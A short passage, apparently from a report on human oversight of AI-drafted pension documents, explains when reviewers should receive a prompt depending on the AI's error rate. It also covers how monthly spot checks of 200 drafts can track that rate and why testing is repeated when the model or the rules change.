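The provider should repeat the test whenever the AI's error rate changes, because a useful prompt can become harmful when the AI improves, even if the staff stays the same. In the two-overseer model, with missed errors ten times as bad as false alarms, everyone should get the prompt if the AI is wrong more than about 7% of the time. Only the deferential overseers should get it between about 1.3% and 7%, and nobody should get it below about 1.3%.

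To notice such a change, the provider could have specialists check 200 randomly chosen drafts each month. If 5% are wrong, the margin of error is about three points, small enough to detect a fall from 25% to 5% but too large to distinguish 5% from 7%. The provider should also run a new test when the model or the pension rules change, even if the error rate stays the same, because the mistakes may differ from those the checks were written to catch.
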